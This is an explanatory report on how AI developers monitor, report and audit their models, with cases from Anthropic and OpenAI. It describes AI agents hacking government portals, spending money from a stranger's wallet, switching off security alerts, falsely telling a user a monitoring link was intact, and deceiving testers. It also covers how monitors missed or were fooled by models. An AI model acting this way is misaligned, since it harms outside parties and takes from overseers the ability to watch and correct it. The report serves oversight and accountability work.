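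The cause was a software setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the affected traffic never reached reviewers. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less skilled of the attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, for instance as a red-teamer, someone paid to try to make the model misbehave.

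The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could search them afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message a person had sent and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

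Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is probably right, but the search is weaker evidence than the number of transcripts suggests. If a random sample of 30 of the 378 transcripts contains no misuse, the 95% upper limit for the whole group is still about 35 transcripts with misuse. Anthropic also thought an attacker could have used a red-teaming job as cover, so this group most needed a full reading. The search also depended on how often Claude Sonnet 5 overlooks a harmful message, which Anthropic could estimate by hiding known examples among the transcripts and counting how many the model flags.

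Anthropic also lowered its confidence in its earlier statements. In its February risk report, published while the gap was still open, it had not considered the feedback platforms. It now rates the risk at that time as low instead of very low, and thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

Anthropic learned of a second failure on the same platforms from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and use models outside their assigned work. One was Claude Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which ran for about two weeks without the biological classifiers blocking anything. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but by then the route had been open for several weeks.

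Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least this bad, but would not have expected the company to choose to tell the public about them. Other developers may well have similar gaps that they haven't found or disclosed.

### Testing the monitor

An empty report can mean that a monitor found nothing or that it was switched off, so an organisation has to test the monitor itself. The most direct way is for staff to regularly send a harmless message, written to set off the filter, through every route on a schedule. They check that the filter blocked the message, that it appears in the log and that it reached a reviewer. A weekly test through a contractor's account would have exposed Anthropic's gap within a week.

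The result of a test may depend on which account sends it. The setting that disabled Anthropic's filters was for internal use, and engineers often exempt their own test traffic from controls in the same way. A test from an engineer's account may therefore pass while customers' or contractors' traffic goes unfiltered, or fail while their traffic is filtered. The test message should take the same route as the traffic it represents, and nothing should mark it as a test until it reaches the reviewer.

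Two simpler checks need no test messages. One is to compare totals from independent systems. If the billing records show 10 million exchanges and the monitor has scanned 9.6 million, someone has to find the other 400,000. The other is to estimate how many alerts each route should produce. Claude Sonnet 5's 1,197 flags over eleven months average three or four a day. Flags from red-teaming exercises would come in clusters, but if live filters normally flagged transcripts at anything like that rate, months without an alert would have meant something was broken. Staff would have to chart the alerts for each route separately, because the company-wide total might have looked normal.

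These checks show that a filter is on, but not that it would stop a skilled attacker, which is much harder to determine.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

When monitoring does find serious harm, the law may require the provider to report it. DLA Piper (2025) sets out the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four things:

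- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Drift can count as a malfunction. According to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, the Commission's draft guidance gives misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy and downtime as examples of malfunctions. The tumour software's rising miss rate would therefore be a malfunction, and the harm to a patient would make it a serious incident. Terms such as "serious harm" remain vague, and DLA Piper reports broad industry criticism of this vagueness.

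Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities under Article 73 of the EU AI Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", a duty that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* traces to Article 55. The EU code of practice specifies that deadline in days for the companies that have signed it.

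| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (EU code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

These are the latest permitted dates. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. The first report may be incomplete. Under the code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. They must also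 look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, and give users a clear way to report them.

The reporting deadline is counted from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. Suppose a city uses AI to rank emergency calls, which the Act treats as high-risk. On 1 March the software ranks a call too low and the caller dies. If the call centre first connects the death with the software during a review on 20 March, the report is due by 30 March, 29 days after the death. A call centre that never reviewed its calls might never have to report anything.

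The centre should tell the provider at once. If it can't reach the provider, or gets no answer within 24 hours, the reporting duty passes to the centre, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The provider must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This rule can conflict with fixing a dangerous fault immediately. A provider can avoid most of the conflict by saving an exact copy of the model, its settings and the relevant logs before changing anything.

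Article 73 largely exempts medical devices because older EU laws already require their makers to report injuries. Under the AI Act, the makers have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, so the hospital's tumour software would come mainly under the older laws. Article 73 is in the same chapter of the Act as the duty to have a monitoring plan, and its start date is just as unclear.

California and New York have their own reporting deadlines. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. California's definition is narrow, covering deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model,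 harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases where a model deceives its own developer. It would probably not cover an agent that broke into a government website but hurt nobody.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents did almost exactly that. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails released by the Australian parliament to reconstruct precisely what followed, with times given in Australian time.

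| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have been told | 92 |

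Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* that the prime minister complained OpenAI had taken "way too long". The email came after 83 days, and nearly two-thirds of that time had passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Only earlier monitoring could have shortened the time before detection, because reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident.

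A reporting deadline would have shortened the 29-day delay that followed. If the EU code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches had applied from 12 August, the Australian government would have heard by 17 August, more than three weeks sooner. Probably no such limit applied, because the breach was in Australia and the agent was an internal model, which the AI Act may not cover.

The Australian side lost time too. OpenAI emailed a public address for security tips, where the message sat unread for almost 36 hours. Senior officials learned of it nine days after it arrived. Developers and governments could remove most of that delay by agreeing in advance on a named contact who is always on call.

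### OpenAI's other cases

OpenAI was under pressure over disclosure before the Medicare case became public. Its agents had filled a German wiki, and Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks without announcing it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident did not fit neatly into the EU code's categories, which cover security breaches and serious harm. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, along with its first six reports.

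OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). They occurred between January and 6 October, mostly in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed most of them months later. The four it added that week all happened in June, and it was unaware of three of them until August or September. In one, a model looking for public data gained access to live systems and changed them. In another, on 26 June, a model found the details of someone else's cryptocurrency wallet online and spent money from it to finish a task. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

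A third model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning repeatedly included the question of whether this was ethical. This evidence was in OpenAI's records in plain language from the first day, but nobody acted on it for months. Storing logs lets a company reconstruct an incident later, but the company can't use them to stop an incident in progress unless someone is reading them.

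An automated grader, an AI model that scores other models' work, did review the hospital-bed run and marked some of the responses correct. Such an error does more damage during training than an ordinary missed alert, because scores shape what the model learns. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist quoted by Forlini, argues that OpenAI's agents had probably been rewarded for successful cheating in this way, which made further cheating more likely. In the October case, the grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Like filters, graders need test signals, such as old transcripts containing known misconduct, mixed in with the new ones.

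OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all of that traffic. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside systems during security tests, widened its monitoring to most other internal use of agents. Both companies had been monitoring their customers more closely than their own models, contractors and experiments, but many of the serious surprises in 2026 came from inside the companies.

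The 19 cases do not show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave. Dividing 19 by a billion runs gives a rate of about one in 50 million, but this figure is meaningless because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, its review certainly missed some, and most runs may have offered no opportunity to do harm. The cluster of cases in May and June is equally hard to interpret. The models may have been more prone to misbehave in those months or had more internet access, or OpenAI may have searched that period more thoroughly.

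### Incident databases

Public databases collect cases from many companies, mostly from the news. The AI Incident Database groups all reports about one event under a single incident number. The database's *OpenAI models*, for example, lists a Chinese surveillance campaign as one incident with six reports and a theft of access to AI cloud services as one incident with two. Counting reports instead of incidents would make the first seem three times as common, when it had only received more coverage.

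The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automates more of the work. An AI system reads news articles, classifies each as describing an incident (harm that has happened) or a hazard (harm that could happen), and writes a short justification. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classifies the case as an incident because users had already lost files and whole databases. The system is fast and fairly consistent, but it relies on the article's account of the event, so if a journalist got the cause wrong, the entry will be wrong too. The GPT-5.6 entry also covers users around the world, so this single incident could represent ten ruined databases or ten thousand.

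An incident database's total cannot be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many times people used AI without an incident. The total also leaves out incidents that never reached the news, and it will rise when journalists become more interested in AI, even if the systems are no more dangerous.

Comparing two databases gives a rough idea of what both have missed. Suppose one lists 60 incidents of a certain kind, another lists 50, and 15 appear in both. The second database has found 15 of the first one's 60, or a quarter. If it finds a quarter of all incidents, its 50 entries imply a total of about 200:

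estimated total = 60 × 50 / 15 = 200

The two databases together contain 95 different incidents, so if the total is about 200, about 105 are missing from both. This estimate assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. But both databases rely on the news and tend to find the same prominent cases, so the true total is probably higher than 200.

The incident databases are more useful as a source of failures to test for. A company that reads the entry about deleted files can give its own agent a copy of a database and a vaguely worded cleanup task, see what the agent deletes, and check whether its backups work.

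## Checking the results through outside audits

A company that reviews its own monitoring tends to search where it already expects trouble. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

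Preparing material for an outsider was enough to expose the gap, before METR had discovered anything. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. But Claude belongs to the same family as the models under investigation, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat part of the search.

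### The terms of an audit

The company and the auditor usually negotiate the terms before the work starts, and those terms largely determine how much the result is worth.

A company and its auditor have to agree on what the auditor will examine. Reviewing documents is the easiest option, but the auditor sees only what the documents include. Anthropic's February risk report did not consider the feedback platforms where the company's biological filters were switched off, so someone who read only that report had no reason to ask about those platforms. Testing a model shows what it can do, but not how well the company monitors it. An auditor with access to internal systems could send a test message through a contractor's account and see whether the filter blocked it. An audit can also fall between these options, as in October 2025, when Anthropic gave METR existing internal materials for a review,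 answered written questions and arranged interviews with key employees.

Another problem is who pays the auditor. In financial auditing, the company under audit normally pays, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no compensation for its assessments. Donors fund METR, and its *Updates* reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

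METR still needs developers' goodwill, because they provide access and tokens. It lists 15 model evaluations since 2023 and carried out 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three had no company involvement and covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. An evaluator can't test an unreleased closed model without permission, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. A regulator could reduce this pressure by charging every developer a fee and choosing the auditors itself.

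The right to decide which audits are published matters even more than the right to redact them. Suppose a company's safeguards are weak enough that 60% of competent auditors would fail them. One audit gives the company a 40% chance of a favourable report. If the company secretly hires three auditors and publishes only the report it likes best, the chance rises to 78% (1 − 0.6³), assuming the auditors reach their conclusions independently. Announcing each audit before it begins, with a publication date, would prevent this.

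Finally, someone has to decide what happens after a bad finding. When METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim about automated research, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for the expected changes, with an appendix explaining the differences. Readers could see how the assessment had changed, but METR had no power to require anything further. A stronger contract could, for example, give the company 30 days to reply in writing and bar it from expanding its use of the model until the auditor had retested the weak point.

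### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The broadest outside assessment so far covered four companies at once. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is about the companies' internal agents, whereas most earlier assessments covered a single model around the time of its release.

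METR wanted to know whether those agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence much as a detective would, into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* summarises what it found:

- **Means:** Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. METR based this on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies, among other evidence.
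- **Motive:** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions in order to finish, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity:** The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and it could fail against an attempt to disable or fool it.

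METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that agents can complete has grown almost sixfold since March, so METR's findings about the agents' limits are probably the most outdated part of its conclusion.

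The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, when METR had to submit some reports for approval. METR still made several concessions to get the companies to take part. The companies could redact non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so a customer can't use the report to find out which of the four has the weakest monitoring.

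The most troubling concession was that, until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without anyone announcing it. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left when it saw where the assessment was heading. METR acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it wants clearer disclosure standards next time.

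### Two sets of terms at Anthropic

In October 2026, METR published a review of the section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers didn't intend, in Anthropic's August risk report. METR wrote the review under much less generous terms than those Anthropic had announced five days before its publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight.

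Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the new terms, and a Ukrainian news report by Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), covers them in more detail.

| | Review of the August report | Access announced on 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| What METR sees | Anthropic's internal version of the risk report | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams use them, and conversations with staff |
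| Working arrangements | Three authors, working only from the report | Six METR employees with company laptops and office space |
| Can Anthropic block publication? | Yes | No |
| What can Anthropic redact? | Any part of the review | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
| Can METR discuss redactions? | It disclosed that there were none | Yes, including whether it thinks they are justified, without revealing the content |

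Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything in the August review, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. That is reassuring about this review, but readers see only the reviews that companies don't veto, so they can learn little from published reviews about how often companies block one.

Anthropic compares the new arrangement with the way regulators station examiners inside large banks. The comparison is fair for daily access, but bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't remove them, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

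Anthropic also says that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It says they need expertise too, including an understanding of how tests can mislead, for instance when a model pretends to share its developer's aims. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, made a similar point about expertise and added that tests should be repeatable, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

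METR easily meets the financial condition. The operational one is harder to judge because its team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers. The consulting firm Accenture, another chosen evaluator, announced a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help clients adopt Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic for its income, so it could meet the financial condition and still have a commercial reason to judge Anthropic favourably. Requiring evaluators to publish all their business dealings with the company would help readers more than only banning dependence.

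It isn't yet clear how narrow the redactions will be in practice. Anthropic could still redact any non-public information from the assessment of research acceleration that METR published on 5 November, and it redacted heavily.

### The White House accord

Outside audits are now also part of American government policy, though not of American law. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories.

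The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House published a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
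| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment in critical areas and stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. This is a sensible priority after a year of break-ins by AI agents.

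The dates are in an odd order, because each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor would check. Audits also have no deadline, so the board committee may meet before the auditor has found anything. And because the standards are internal, six companies could adopt six different minimums.

Stan confirms that the pledges remain voluntary, and a company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. For now, American developers face firmer obligations in Europe, where the AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model even without its provider's consent. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require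 them to hire any.

Professional auditors have criticised the accord for a different reason. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them. It could also agree to a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks, and customers might mistake a favourable result for a general endorsement. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on auditors' work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also written by an auditor, adds that careful firms need protection from being undercut by careless ones.

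Both authors would profit from such rules, because their firms sell audits. The argument is still sound, but rules copied from accounting could exclude METR, which knows how to test frontier models, and admit firms that have never tested one. Desai accepts that auditing experience and technical knowledge are both necessary.

### New York City's audit law

If the accord became law, its drafters could learn from New York City, which in July 2023 became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to help decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must check the software every year for race and gender bias. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the software.

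The city's rules cover much of what Desai finds missing from the accord. An auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, although the employer may pay for the audit. The rules also specify the calculation, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group.

Few employers published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports (4.6% of employers) and 13 notices to applicants (3.3%).

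These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some don't use such tools, and the law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which each employer decides for itself. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website therefore can't tell whether the company has broken the law. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation.

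Employers' discretion may also explain why nearly all the published audits had selection ratios above 80%. A ratio below that is the usual rule of thumb for discrimination. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 30 get a ratio below 80%. If half of the employers with good results publish them but only a tenth of those with bad results do, the public will see 35 good audits and 3 bad ones. About 92% of the published audits would be good, compared with 70% of all the audits.

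Even an accurately reported selection ratio can fail to reveal a serious bias, as happened with the recruitment tool in the earlier example. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a terrible result and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

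The lesson for the White House accord is that it would need more than a definition of independence. Someone other than the company would also have to decide which systems need an audit, and a regulator would have to look for missing audits without waiting for complaints. Checking only six signatories would be far easier than policing every employer in New York.

### Whether the evidence should be public

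Auditors also need specific claims to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to prove or disprove, that no settled methods exist for testing them, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. For example, an auditor could check a statement such as "our monitor caught 27 of 30 staged attempts in September", but not a statement that the risk is low.

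Cotra, writing in her own name and not METR's, concludes that producing more evidence is a higher priority than verifying existing claims. She thinks outside investigators should work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for ways to test them and publishing as much of their data as possible.

She expects three benefits from publication. Developers could copy each other's safety methods, which they rarely share in private because of legal and social barriers between competitors. Outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but have less to gain from rapid development, could help decide the safety standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one, and companies will be tempted to choose the friendly evaluator.

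Anthropic replies that it can't safely publish everything relevant. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It proposes that evaluators see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions on the public's behalf.

The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold some kinds of evidence. A detailed account of how to get past a company's monitoring would help attackers until the company fixed the weakness, which justifies delaying publication but seldom justifies permanent secrecy. The commercial argument for secrecy is also partly about safety, since publishing a technique that speeds up AI research could accelerate the whole industry. But neither argument justifies withholding the wording of a staff survey, the number of incidents or the share of staged attempts that a monitor caught.

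Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible. When METR published its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face in August, it described its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra thinks a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she could. Past incidents may be the easiest case, however, because most of the evidence concerns what the agents did. Evidence about how fast a company is improving its models often consists of trade secrets.

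In those cases, a company could show the redacted material to a second evaluator with no ties to the first, and let it publish whether it reached the same conclusion. This would guard against a lenient or mistaken evaluator with little risk to the company's secrets. It wouldn't provide the other two benefits, because rival developers and outside scientists still wouldn't see the evidence.

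## Does monitoring keep AI systems under control?

An auditor can confirm that a company monitors its AI systems as it says it does, but the systems may still do harm. Monitoring keeps a problem under control only if someone detects the problem, the finding reaches a person with the authority to act, that person acts, and the action makes the problem rarer or less harmful.

The success rates of the links multiply. Suppose a company detects half of the serious problems with its AI agents, and each of the other three links works 95% of the time. The company then brings about 43% of the problems under control (0.5 × 0.95³). Perfect reporting would raise that share to only 45%, while detecting 60% of the problems would raise it to 51%. A company should therefore find its weakest link before spending money on improvements.

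| Link | Evidence that it holds | Evidence that it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitors catch most real and staged problems within hours or days | Outsiders or a much later review find the problem |
| Reporting | A dated record shows that someone able to stop the work received an accurate finding | The alert never arrives, or staff wrongly dismiss it |
| Action | A decision differs from the original plan because of the finding | Work continues as planned, without a recorded reason |
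| Reduction | The problem becomes rarer than in a similar group without the change | The problem returns or moves somewhere else |

The hardest thing to prove is that monitoring reduces the number of incidents. Suppose a company's AI agents break into outside systems 20 times in June, the company strengthens its monitoring in July, and it counts 10 break-ins in August. The monitoring may have halved the number, but the company may also have changed its model or cut the agents' internet access. Companies also tend to tighten monitoring after an unusually bad month, so the next count would probably have been lower anyway.

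Telling these explanations apart requires a comparison group of similar agents without the stronger monitoring. There are only a few leading AI developers, all of them monitor their systems in some way, and they choose which cases to publish. The published cases can show which step worked or failed on a particular occasion, but not how much monitoring improves AI safety on average.

### Problems found late

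The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 were mainly a failure of detection. The company was testing how well its models could hack fictional targets in an outside partner's test environment. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company discovered the incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. The earliest dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

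The search took a day, but about three months had passed before anyone thought to start it. It missed the fourth break-in, which went unnoticed for about seven months.

In April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and it was also extending the monitoring of its internal coding agents. Anthropic later acknowledged that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

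Random sampling is a poor way to catch incidents as rare as the three found in July, which involved six of 141,006 test runs. A 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of those six runs, and even a 10% sample would have had only a 47% chance.

Tests before release gave no warning either. Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that had mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real and that could not be solved using the permitted targets. It has since added one but expects other gaps in its tests remain.

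Zvi Mowshowitz cites these incidents to challenge Anthropic's August risk report, which relies partly on the argument that automated monitoring would reveal a badly misaligned model. He points out that Anthropic noticed the break-ins only after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look, and asks how sure it can be of noticing next time.

Anthropic has an answer to part of this objection. When it tested its new monitors on the incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that review models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case. The model had written that the systems were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the behaviour as causing no real harm.

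OpenAI was also slow to detect problems. According to Fortune (2026), it only learned of the Hugging Face break-in a week later. It took up to 54 days to record the Medicare breach. Anthropic's biological filters were off on its feedback platforms for eleven months.

Detection may also be getting harder. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), its findings from tests of frontier models before release. The paper reports that many of the properties that let people oversee these models are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. A detection rate measured on this year's models may be too optimistic for next year's, so companies need to measure it again for every new model.

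### Findings that don't get through

Monitoring can detect a problem and still fail if nobody receives the alert. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 3 October an OpenAI agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team. The agent had an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching the company's Slack history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts.

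OpenAI discovered the other case on 6 October. An agent migrating a program removed the program's connection to the monitoring system to match a reference version, then told the user it hadn't. Removing the connection stopped detection, and the false answer made the user less likely to notice.

Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents tried too hard to finish their tasks, but it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), the company did not consider the incidents its most severe.

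In the design of a monitoring system, the agents' ability to change it matters more than their motives. An agent without permission to edit its own monitoring can't disable it through a misunderstanding. A separate system should also raise an alarm whenever the expected monitoring signals stop.

Monitoring can also fail because of how people handle its warnings. By spring 2026, Anthropic's automated monitors were flagging faulty training environments (tasks with scoring rules, on which a model practises) faster than its staff could deal with them. In some cases reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now making it harder to dismiss a warning.

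Developers sometimes detect a problem but explain it wrongly. On 30 July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which often described the real internet as a simulation. By September, it had rerun the models with altered evidence and examined their internal activity. It concluded that the models had explained away signs that the systems were real, and had been willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. It regretted making strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model had written.

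A manager who hears that a network was badly configured will fix the network, but one who hears that a model is reckless will also want to change how the company trains it.

A company's leaders can also know about a problem while the public does not, as happened when OpenAI's agents filled the German wiki with posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its silence only the day after outside researchers had published their count of roughly 17,000 posts. People who could restrain the agents had known about the problem, but OpenAI's silence kept outsiders from judging whether they had done enough.

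### Decisions that measurement changed

The clearest case of a company cancelling a release because of test results is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). In internal tests, the model reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

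On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's explanation in its title. Detection, reporting and action all worked before any customer could use the model, and OpenAI gave up a major product while preparing to go public.

Over the summer, OpenAI had tightened the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused some frontier training for two weeks, strengthened its alignment training and raised its alignment thresholds. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted one of them on 28 August under new requirements. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start using it.

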